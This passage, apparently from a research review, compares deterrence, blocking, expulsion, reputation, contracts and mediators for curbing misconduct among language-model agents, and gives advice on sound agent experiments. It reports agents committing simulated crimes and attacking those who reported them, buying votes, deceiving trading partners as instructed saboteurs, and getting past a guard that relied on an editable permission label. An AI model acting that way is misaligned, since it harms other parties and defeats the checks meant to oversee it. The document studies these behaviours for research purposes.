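Outside such a game, a regulator would also have to know whom to fine. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer can slightly alter a sanctioned agent and release it again under a new name, with a clean record. In larger populations, it can be hard to tell which agents caused a collusive outcome. Heavier fines do not solve either problem, and they may discourage agents from legitimate cooperation. A designer using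 escalating penalties therefore needs to attach them to something offenders cannot easily replace, such as the company that owns the agent.

### Deterrence and prevention in a simulated town

Emergence World, a simulation built by the company Emergence AI, places ten language model agents in a town where they talk, work, vote and make laws. They can also attack each other, steal and set fire to buildings. The town has a police station, but in the first season nothing happened when an agent reported a crime.

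Emergence AI ran the town for up to 15 days with each of four models, and once with a mixture of them. The Grok agents became extremely violent, and all ten died within four days. All ten GPT-5-mini agents also died, although there was little violence among them. There was a lot of violence among the Gemini agents, but all ten survived. Each version ran only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

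Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town to test what happens when someone enforces the rules. They used only Grok agents, as the hardest case. Each agent had a turn every simulated hour and could choose from 39 tools, four of which were crimes (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson). Punching and intimidating raised an agent's Influence, a score that determined its wages.

The main comparison had four conditions, with five runs of three simulated days each:

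- With *no enforcement*, agents could commit crimes without any penalty.
- Under *deterrence with witnesses*, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. The program accepted a correct report with a probability between 6.5% and 48.6%, depending on the crime, to match how often police in New South Wales take legal action. It then punished the offender.
- Under *deterrence with a signed record*, every action left a digitally signed entry, so the program could prove any correct report.
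- Under *prevention*, the program refused all four crime tools.

All three authors helped design the blocking rules in this experiment, and two designed the protocol for signing actions, so they have an interest in showing that the rules and the protocol work. To limit the influence of that interest, they registered their hypotheses and methods before each study and published the code and data from every run.

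| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Deterrence with witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Deterrence with a signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime was higher under both forms of deterrence than with no enforcement, but the increase could easily be chance because results varied widely between runs with identical rules. With a signed record, the number of crimes per run ranged from 2 to 123.

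One agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of the crimes. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a drawback. Among the other nine agents, crimes fell from 39 to 18 with witnesses and to 9 with a signed record. These numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if deterrence worked on agents with no reason to seek conflict.

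Prevention was certain to result in zero crimes because the program blocked them all. Agents still attempted 37 crimes, and 36 of the attempts came from Anchor. In an earlier study, the program allowed a limited number of each type of crime. In one run, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and started punching instead. Rules that block only the most common offence may therefore just replace one harm with another.

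Blocking crime also did not guarantee that the town survived. In one of three runs of the earlier study, most agents died from lack of energy even though none could commit a crime. The same study found that signed records without enforcement had no clear effect on crime, so even a perfect record of offences apparently does little unless somebody acts on it.

Deterrence had little chance to work in the main comparison because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they rarely did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which agents could report from anywhere, with five two-day runs for each form of deterrence. Agents now filed about one report for every three crimes. The program accepted 42% of reports with witnesses and 92% with a signed record. Agents committed 154 crimes in the runs with witnesses and 118 in the runs with a signed record, which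 had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs. Agents other than Anchor committed 28 and 11 of these crimes, respectively.

Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. When a sanctioned agent committed another crime, it did so within about one simulated hour in half of cases. After eight sanctions, the offender committed no further crime, but seven of these came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time to reoffend.

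Offenders also attacked agents who had reported them, 61 times in the main comparison and 32 times in the follow-up. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution, and humans who are targeted also retaliate. But Anchor attacked so many agents that some of its victims would have been reporters anyway. To identify revenge, an experimenter would need to compare how often an offender attacked an agent before and after that agent reported it.

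### What certainty, severity and honesty contribute

Anchor's profile may not be the only reason sanctions failed to stop it. Intimidation, the most common crime, earned the offender 80 points of Influence, and an offender lost 210 if a report was proven. By the condition for deterrence above, this penalty deters crime only if the town punishes at least 38% of crimes, which it never did. The table shows how large the penalty would have needed to be to deter crime, treating every crime as intimidation.

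| How crimes came to light | Proven reports per 100 crimes | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at the station, signed record | 4 | 1,891 |
| Reports at the station, witnesses | 6 | 1,256 |
| Reports from anywhere, witnesses | 14 | 587 |
| Reports from anywhere, signed record | 31 | 262 |
| Program detects every crime | 100 | 80 |

Even an agent that cared only about Influence would have kept offending in every version that Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested. Their conclusion that findings about human deterrence may not apply to agents is therefore stronger than this evidence supports. A better test would raise the penalty, perhaps to 400 points, keep the signed record and easy reporting, and include an offender whose profile does not call for conflict.

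The other nine agents offended less with a signed record even though crime was still profitable. They may have responded to the prompt's statement that the town would always prove a reported crime, without working out the expected loss. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, their design leaves open whether the signed record itself made the difference or only the announcement of it in the prompt.

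For an agent that maximizes its expected points, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the penalty leaves the deterrent unchanged. Research on people finds that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and a designer has practical reasons to prefer certainty for agents too. More certain punishment allows smaller penalties, which do less damage when the enforcer makes a mistake. If a program detects offences itself, as the market regulator did, nobody has to report them and risk an attack.

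The evidence that severity deters agents is less direct. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play 10,000 people of varied age, income and background and decide whether each would shoplift, attack someone in a bar or take part in the sex trade. Simulated crime rose sharply when the prompt implied that people rarely got into trouble. It fell as the described punishment became harsher, and reached zero when serious consequences were described as likely.

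"Serious consequences likely" describes both a severe punishment and a high chance of receiving it, so the experiment does not show which mattered. An experimenter could separate the two effects by stating the penalty and its probability as numbers and varying each on its own. Each simulated person also made only one decision, and nobody was punished. The results therefore show that a model responds to a threat in its prompt when it imagines what a person would do, but not that an agent pursuing its own task would change its behaviour after a fine.

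Certain or severe punishment doesn't help if the enforcer punishes the wrong agents. Wang and colleagues also simulated a dispute between a company and three workers who could go to court. In one version, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed. The workers then filed about half as many lawsuits (3.7 per run instead of 7), while the company filed about five times as many (4.3 instead of 0.8). These figures are rough because each version had only six runs, but they suggest that when the enforcer is biased, the stronger side can use the sanctioning system against the weaker one.

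In the simulated town, a dishonest organisation that ran the central enforcer could shield its own agents and convict innocent ones. It could not do this when every organisation checked the record for itself.

Elections may not remove a bad enforcer either. In the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues, groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. When the manager earned 5 tokens per round, agents running on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals for votes, which they had not done when the job was unpaid. Claude and Qwen agents had offered such deals even without a salary.

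A simple program with published rules is easier to check than an elected agent and needs no salary. However, a designer may still need an agent if enforcement requires judgement. The designer should then keep the power to replace that agent and let the other parties see the evidence behind each fine.

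## Exclusion, reputation, contracts and mediators as alternatives

A designer may not need costly punishment. Members can instead expel a free rider, reward contributors, avoid partners with a bad record, sign a contract or let a mediator act for them. These alternatives usually destroy less of the group's earnings than punishment does, but most of them require something punishment does not, such as identities that agents cannot change or a third party that can check what happened.

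### Voting to expel free riders

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, tested expulsion with 128 students. Groups of 16 played 15 rounds with 10 experimental dollars each, and every dollar contributed paid 0.20 to each member. After every round but the last, members saw one another's contributions and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half voted against a member, that person spent the remaining rounds in a second group with an endowment of only 5 dollars. Everyone who had voted for the expulsion paid 25 cents.

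If all 16 contribute everything, each earns 32 dollars per round. A lone free rider earns 40 for one round, but only about 5 per round after being expelled to the second group, because that group soon stopped contributing. Free riding therefore gains 8 dollars once and loses about 27 in every remaining round.

Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the endowment in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached 98% by round 12. These groups expelled 4.5 members on average. Other students played with expulsion twice, and their groups expelled an average of 1.25 members the second time.

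A few students voted to expel high contributors, but the groups expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest. Requiring half the votes seems to have prevented the antisocial punishment that a single member can inflict under peer punishment.

Average earnings, including those of expelled members, were higher in all 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it. The gain came from the threat of expulsion, because removing a complete free rider did not raise anyone else's earnings in this game. Where members divide a pot equally, expulsion also raises the remaining members' earnings directly. In the group of twelve from the first section, removing a lone free rider raises the others' earnings from 29.3 to 32 tokens each per round.

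Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when no vote followed. A later experiment, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed an expulsion vote only after round 5. Contributions were higher when members also expected a vote on punishment after round 10.

Agents may not vote as these students did. Cinyabuguma and colleagues set the voting fee so that people who cared only about money, and knew that everyone else did too, would never vote to expel. In Rehm's fishing groups, agents voted down nearly all laws that would have removed a member. A program that automatically expels anyone below a published minimum removes the need for a vote.

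### When an expelled agent can return

In the student experiment, identities were fixed and expulsion was permanent. If an expelled agent could instead rejoin in the next round under a new name, it could free ride and earn 40 dollars in every round, while the members who voted it out kept paying the fee.

Expulsion deters such an agent only if a new identity costs more than the agent gains by free riding before the group removes it. A designer can create that cost with an entry deposit that members forfeit if expelled. In this game, the deposit would have to exceed 8 dollars for each round a free rider can expect to last. Tying membership to the company that owns the agent, as the previous section suggested for fines, also works if companies are harder to replace than agents.

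Reputation has the same weakness. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a reputation as a valuable asset that can serve as collateral. It stops working as collateral if newcomers are trusted as much as established members, because an agent can then abandon a bad reputation without penalty. Giving newcomers little trust at first makes a good reputation worth protecting, but honest newcomers then have to earn trust slowly.

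### Rewarding contributors

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, found that reward maintained contributions as well as punishment did and led to higher total earnings. When people could do both, rewarding raised contributions and earnings, while punishing lowered earnings and did not affect contributions. According to *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, the experiment had 192 students play in fixed groups of four for up to 50 rounds, with punishment, reward, both or neither available.

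The fixed groups probably mattered. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* describes two experiments in which people did not learn who had rewarded them. Rewards raised cooperation only temporarily in one, and in the other they worked only if they gave the recipient more than they cost the giver. Being able to leave may also matter. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, Bravo and Squazzoni (2013) found that punishment by itself had a stronger effect on cooperation than reward, but that reward had the stronger effect when participation was voluntary.

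Rewards can also sustain the wrong behaviour. In *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, people who could reward one another kept contributing to a project they knew was wasteful, apparently because contributors received rewards. Language model agents reward more readily than they punish, so a designer should check that the agents' rewards go to useful contributions.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

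Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini a reputation system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and another of its own standing. It then decides whether to stay connected to that partner and whether to gossip about it.

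The agents played three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could keep or break its promise to share the returns. The table shows average cooperation in the last five rounds, over five runs.

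| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues measured the tone of gossip in the energy-saving game and found that about 90% of it was positive, which may explain why gossip added little to the full system. Agents warned one another about bad partners much less than people do.

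The effect of reputations is large, but its cause is uncertain. The version without reputations removed the agents' assessments of both themselves and others. Agents may have cooperated to keep their partners, or because the program repeatedly prompted them to consider how others saw them. Removing only the self-assessments would help separate these explanations.

### How a mediator or a contract changes the payoffs

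Reputation still leaves each agent free to exploit its current partner. Mediators and contracts change what an agent can gain by doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Tewolde and colleagues, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

The next version of the game adds a mediator with a published plan. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Each cell shows A's points, then B's.

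| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never gives A less than defecting, and it gives A more if B delegates. If both delegate, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the mediator doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both defecting is also an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

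A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice, because a player gains 1 point by defecting. Neither player needs to trust the other once both have signed, but either can refuse to sign.

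Contract payments also destroy no tokens. In the group of twelve, a contract could require a member who contributes nothing to pay 18 tokens to the others. The free rider would end up with 31.3 tokens, the same as after receiving six punishment tokens, but the group would keep the 24 tokens that punishment destroys.

### Four mechanisms in four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation and contracts with two mechanisms that rely on future play. Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under reputation, players get new random partners each round and see those partners' records from the last three rounds. One version shows only what a partner did and what was done in return. The other also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, which can reveal whether a defection was a justified response to a defector.

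Six models played against one another in every combination, three times each. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played three other games:

- In a three-player *public goods game*, each player contributes everything or nothing.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and naming the lower one brings a bonus at the other's expense.
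- In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows average payoffs after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
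|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | n/a |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | n/a |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

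Contracts did best on average, but their advantage over repetition depended on the game. Repetition came close to contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and beat them in the trust game. Contracts did much better in the other two games, including the public goods game, which most resembles a population sharing one pot. After selection, repetition did about as well as contracts or mediation, so a designer who can exclude weaker models, and whose agents keep the same partners, may not need contracts or mediation.

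Mediation did much worse than contracts in the public goods game, partly because one player who doesn't delegate can spoil cooperation for all three. If the mediator still cooperates for the other two, they earn 1 point each, no more than if everyone defected, while the player who didn't delegate earns 2. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

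The poor results for reputation contrast with those of Ren and colleagues, whose agents could drop bad partners. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so an agent could respond to a defector only by defecting itself, which also damaged its own record. Their agents defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so cooperating did little to earn an agent better treatment.

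The agents also did not respond to the incentive as theory predicts. A reputation is worth more when the game is likely to continue, but in the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. Ren and colleagues used a different model and different instructions, so partner choice may not explain the whole gap. Designers who rely on reputation should still let agents refuse partners.

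Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, because other players had signed contracts that transferred points to it. Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Claude's average is imprecise because its results in the public goods game varied widely. Even so, designers should probably cap the points a contract can transfer, so that other agents cannot exploit those that agree to generous terms.

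### A market with eighteen agents

In CoopEval, a program carries out contracts and mediators' plans perfectly, and each game needs only one agreement. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested similar institutions in a more complex setting. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents, told to care only about their own utility, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Producing a unit lowered an agent's utility by 1, and a unit gave 3 to an agent that needed it. In any trade, the agent receiving an offer could take the goods without delivering its own.

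The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. All agents could talk, and seven of the conditions added an institution. Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated: four in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151. The table gives the average utility of an honest agent, summed over the rounds.

| Institution | Rounds 1–50, before the cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
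| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with escalating fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, it exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. This prevents cheating in the way the simulated town blocked crimes, but only for agents that opt in. The mediator charged no fee, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades.

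Honest agents earned more than twice as much with the mediator as under costly sanctions, where an agent could spend 1 unit to destroy 3 of another's. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result under sanctions to agents leaving punishment to others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a market where nobody punishes should do about as well as one with communication only, and the market with sanctions did 43% worse. Much of the gap existed before any cheats arrived. Agents may have wasted utility on sanctions, or traded less because sanctions were available.

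In the court, an agent paid 1 unit to file a complaint, a guilty defendant paid 5, and the victim received 3. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged agents from filing. But utility fell by 30%, which should not have happened if the court was simply unused.

Contracts did worse here than in CoopEval, probably because each trade needed a separate contract. Agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts and let another 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, although the penalty for a breach was 6 units. A flat penalty deters only small breaches, because an agent that keeps three units it had promised could exchange them elsewhere for goods worth 9.

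Each agent's reputation score started at 1.0, and each trade moved it a tenth of the way towards 1 after a success or towards 0 after a defection. Cheats therefore started with perfect scores, and a known cheat could have restored its score by changing its name. If newcomers started at 0 instead, an honest one would need 22 successful trades in a row to reach 0.9.

Each condition ran only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. In the market with a mediator, Ng and Shen later replaced the simple cheats with language model agents instructed to sabotage the market. The first set of instructions raised honest agents' utility by 14%, and the most damaging set lowered it by 13.3%. The mediator's lead over free choice of partners was only 15%, about the same size as these changes, so it is weak evidence that the mediator is better. Its lead over the court and costly sanctions is much harder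 to attribute to chance.

The most damaging saboteurs cited real trades and then falsely claimed that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with one another than they did when facing simple cheats. Even a mediator that can guarantee agreed trades cannot make agents trust each other enough to propose them.

### What these alternatives cost, and when punishment is still needed

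Agents do not always write good contracts. In CoopEval's trust game, most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time, even though each player had just two actions. If the task is known and recurring, a designer can write and test one contract in advance, which also saves agents from negotiating every trade.

Someone also has to check what each party did. Both experiments avoided this problem because the program had access to every action. Outside a simulation, confirming that an agent delivered a report on time is easy, but confirming that the report left out nothing important is much harder. Enforcement is also only as reliable as the record it uses. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), agents got past a guard that relied on an editable permission label.

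The enforcer must then be able to collect what a party owes. The simplest way is to take a deposit from each side before work starts, though this ties up money and requires everyone to trust whoever holds it. Users must place similar trust in a mediator, since it acts for them and may control their goods.

No contract can list every harm in advance. Ng and Shen cite a 2026 proof by Huang and colleagues that, when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do and what would be best for the group. For example, if several companies' agents share a computing cluster, one might find a new way to speed up its own jobs by slowing everyone else's. No contract clause or filter would prevent this, because nobody had thought of it. The other agents may also be unable to expel the agent if its owner has paid for access.

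Punishment after the fact is then the only one of these tools that can leave the agent worse off for its behaviour. The companies can agree in advance that an arbitrator may fine members for harms the contract does not name, and pay deposits to cover the fines. If they cannot agree on an arbitrator, or the offender never signed, the members have to punish the offender themselves. Peer punishment is therefore most useful where members cannot exclude an offender, could not have specified the harm beforehand and have no authority that can act for them.

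## Running an agent experiment whose result can be trusted

An experimenter can collect thousands of decisions from agents in an afternoon and still learn little about the institution being tested. Most of the precautions below guard against errors that have affected published work on agents. Most examples concern peer punishment, but the same steps apply to expulsion, contracts or a central enforcer.

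### Change only the sanction

A population with sanctions needs a control population that is otherwise identical. Without one, the experimenter may credit the sanctions with an effect that came from something introduced alongside them.

In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishing lake, many models sustained the fish stock longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. But the added sentence also stated the largest sustainable catch. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that most of the improvement came from that number, not the moral principle.

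A punishment stage usually adds a prompt, a list of everyone's contributions and extra tokens. The control condition should include them all, for instance by letting agents assign points that change nobody's earnings. If contributions rise as much with these points as with real fines, the fines did not cause the rise. The contribution prompt must describe the stage in both conditions.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, show how closely two experimental conditions can be matched. They simulated a settlement where a tribunal decides who sabotaged a mine, and compared two versions of the program that differed only in one recorded code change, which added a rule about what evidence the tribunal could use. With the rule, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 4 of 107 sabotage cases, instead of 44. In later experiments, they also checked that the program behaved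 exactly as before when the experimental change was switched off, which was possible because the inhabitants were deterministic programs. With language model agents, an experimenter can at least compare the two sets of prompts line by line.

A good control can also show that a supposedly essential feature adds little. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia et al., 2025) re-examined a study of negotiating agents and found that a single agent often did about as well as several agents negotiating.

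### Count runs as observations

Agents in a group react to one another, so one generous opening move or one early fine can shift every later decision in that run. Treating those decisions as independent makes chance differences look significant. A tiny margin of error in a study with only a few runs is a warning sign of this mistake.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports 108 sessions of a public goods game, each with ten agents and ten rounds, for a total of 10,800 contribution decisions. But the sessions cover 36 conditions, so each condition has 300 decisions from only three sessions.

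A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If N members play in groups of size g, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

For 35 agents in five groups of seven, this gives:

| Correlation between members | Effective number of observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 21.9 |
| 0.25 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 |
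| 1 | 5 |

If the correlation between agents in the same group is 0.5, the true margin of error for five groups of seven is twice as wide as it would be for 35 independent agents. Making the groups larger hardly helps. Five groups of 70 contain ten times as many agents, but the effective sample size rises only from 8.75 to 9.9. Running ten groups of seven doubles the effective sample size to 17.5.

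The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its normalized efficiency, and compare those numbers. Three runs per condition are too few for a standard rank test, because chance alone would completely separate the runs with sanctions from those without, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With four runs per condition, this would happen one time in 35. Even four runs are enough only if the effect is very large. An experimenter needs about 17 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs, and about 64 for a difference half that size.

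Pairing runs with the same random seed can help, but less than it seems to. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, a seed fixes the simulated world's random choices but not the model's answers. In their follow-up study, the run with the signed record had fewer crimes in four of five pairs. Even if the record made no difference, this would happen by chance in at least four of five pairs 19% of the time.

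Experimenters should also name their main comparison in advance. The benefit of lawmaking in Rehm's fishing groups, for example, looks significant by itself (p = 0.035) but not after correction for his six comparisons.

### Use several model families and mixed groups

Copies of one model tend to make similar choices even before they interact, as when most of Anthropic's agents independently picked the same name for their work. In one run described by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, all seven o3-mini agents contributed 10 tokens in every round, including the first. The run's 105 contributions are evidence of one habit of one model, and more runs with o3-mini would measure that habit more precisely but would not show whether other models share it.

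The formula above also applies to runs of the same model. Rehm ran eight models five times each. If runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 runs give about as much information as 13 independent ones for a conclusion about models in general. Experiments should therefore report the effect for each model. In Rehm's abundant environment, lawmaking improved survival for five of the eight models and reduced it for one.

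Results for each model alone do not predict how a mixture will behave. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) had different models fish from the same lake. The table shows how many of the 12 months the fish lasted on average.

| Group of five | Months |
|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 3 GPT-4o-mini, 2 DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 3 DeepSeek-V3 | 6.3 |
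| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 4 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 |
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 4 GPT-4-turbo | 3.7 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo look interchangeable when each plays only with copies of itself, but only the DeepSeek-V3 group survived when it included one GPT-4o-mini agent. The averages are rough, since the 6.3-month figure comes from three runs that lasted 3, 4 and 12 months.

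A reasonable minimum is to test three model families from different developers, each alone and in mixed groups, with and without the sanction. If the designer knows which models the real population will contain, the mixed groups should match that population.

### Check that agents understand the payoffs

An agent that misreads the payoffs can look generous. One o1-preview agent in the migration game wrote that contributing all 20 tokens "maximizes my individual payoff regardless of others' actions". It had calculated its payoff as if it were alone in the institution, where each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens. With even one other member, a token returns only 0.8 to its contributor, so the claim is false.

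Mistakes like this can show up in the agents' written reasoning, or as contributions that stay the same when the payoffs change. An experimenter can look for them with a short quiz, held in a separate conversation so that it does not coach the agents who play. For a group of seven with 20 tokens each, a multiplier of 1.6 and three-to-one punishment, suitable questions are:

- What do you earn if the other six contribute everything and you contribute nothing? (47.4 tokens)
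- What do you earn if you contribute everything too? (32 tokens)
- How much do you lose if two members each spend three punishment tokens on you? (18 tokens)

A model that answers all three correctly has the figures it needs to work out that free riding is profitable only without punishment. If a model fails, worked examples in the prompt may help. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) includes such examples in its three-agent public goods game. Worked examples should cover both contributing and free riding, because a single example could suggest the expected choice. If the model still fails, its results should go in a separate table, since they do not show how an agent responds to incentives it understands.

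Agents can understand the payoffs and still expect nobody to punish them. Teo asked agents to predict what others would contribute. Asking them to also predict the fines they will receive would help distinguish an agent that expects to escape punishment from one that expects a fine and free-rides anyway.

### Vary the wording while keeping the payoffs fixed

A result may hold for only one prompt. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishing game so that housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable, but kept the mathematics the same. Of the 11 models that played both versions, three lasted the full 12 months in every fishing run and eight in every rubbish run.

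Curvo and colleagues suggest that agents take more care to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to name large numbers, which would empty the lake when the number is how much to take, but get the house cleaned when it is how much work to do. Either way, a designer who tested only one version would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

In Rehm's experiment, the share of agents who approved their own removal from the group ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on one sentence in the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a community project and concluded that the models' behaviour stayed largely the same, although free riding by o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. They ran the rewritten version only once, so the fall could be chance. The new text also wasn't neutral, since it called the sanctioning institution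 "accountable" and told agents that their success depended on working together.

The remedy is to write several versions and run each one with and without the sanction. Contributions may differ between versions, but the sanction should change them in the same direction each time. A separate comparison should vary the agents' goal, because changing the goal changes more than the wording. For instance, Madmoun and Lahlou tell each agent that its "sole objective" is to maximize its personal score, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal.

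### Disguise the game

Agents may be recalling published experiments instead of responding to the payoffs. Some prompts make this easier, such as the one used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which begins by telling agents that they are playing a public goods game.

Teo's results show what recall might look like. Agents contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when they knew it would last ten rounds, as theory predicts. But telling them that they had reached the final round did not make them contribute less. Teo concludes that the agents retrieve a typical response for each kind of game rather than working out what to do in the current round. This is plausible, but an agent that is simply cooperative or reasons poorly could behave the same way. Not every model behaves this way, since Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the final round of Affonso's games.

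Matching human averages does not rule out recall either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed agents on the networks used in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment with people. As the title indicates, the agents reproduced people's collective pattern of cooperation but not their individual behaviour.

An experimenter can test for recall by moving the game to an unfamiliar setting, such as companies sharing a computing cluster, with unusual numbers and none of the standard vocabulary. If agents pass the payoff quiz in both versions but the sanction works only in the familiar one, recall is a likely explanation.

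A stronger test changes the rules so that the famous result would be a mistake. In a group of four, a multiplier of 5 returns 1.25 tokens to the contributor for each token contributed, so even a selfish agent should contribute everything. If agents understand this and have been told to maximize their points, but still start at about half and then give less, they are probably reproducing the famous result instead of responding to the payoffs. Another version makes each punishment token remove only a tenth of a token. If this raises contributions as much as a three-token fine does, the agents are not responding to the size of the loss.

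### Log unreadable answers separately

If a program counts a reply as zero whenever it cannot find a valid choice in it, as Teo's program did for punishment, the results can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that agents contribute 12 tokens on average in both conditions, but 2% of replies are unreadable in the control and 12% with the longer sanction prompts. Counting the unreadable replies as zero gives averages of 11.8 and 10.6 tokens, so the sanction appears to reduce contributions by 1.2 tokens.

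The error shows up as an unexplained cluster of zeros, often in one model or condition. The program should ask the agent once more and, if that fails, record the answer as missing. The game still needs a number to continue, so the program can reuse the agent's last valid choice and flag it. The experimenter can then recalculate the result twice, once with every missing contribution set to 0 and once with every one set to 20. If the conclusion changes, too many answers are missing to support it.

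Whole runs can fail too. Marsden and colleagues wrote their rules for voiding a run before collecting data, and never counted a technical failure as a result. Without such rules, an experimenter may be tempted to find technical faults only in runs with unwelcome results.

### Plant a persistent free rider

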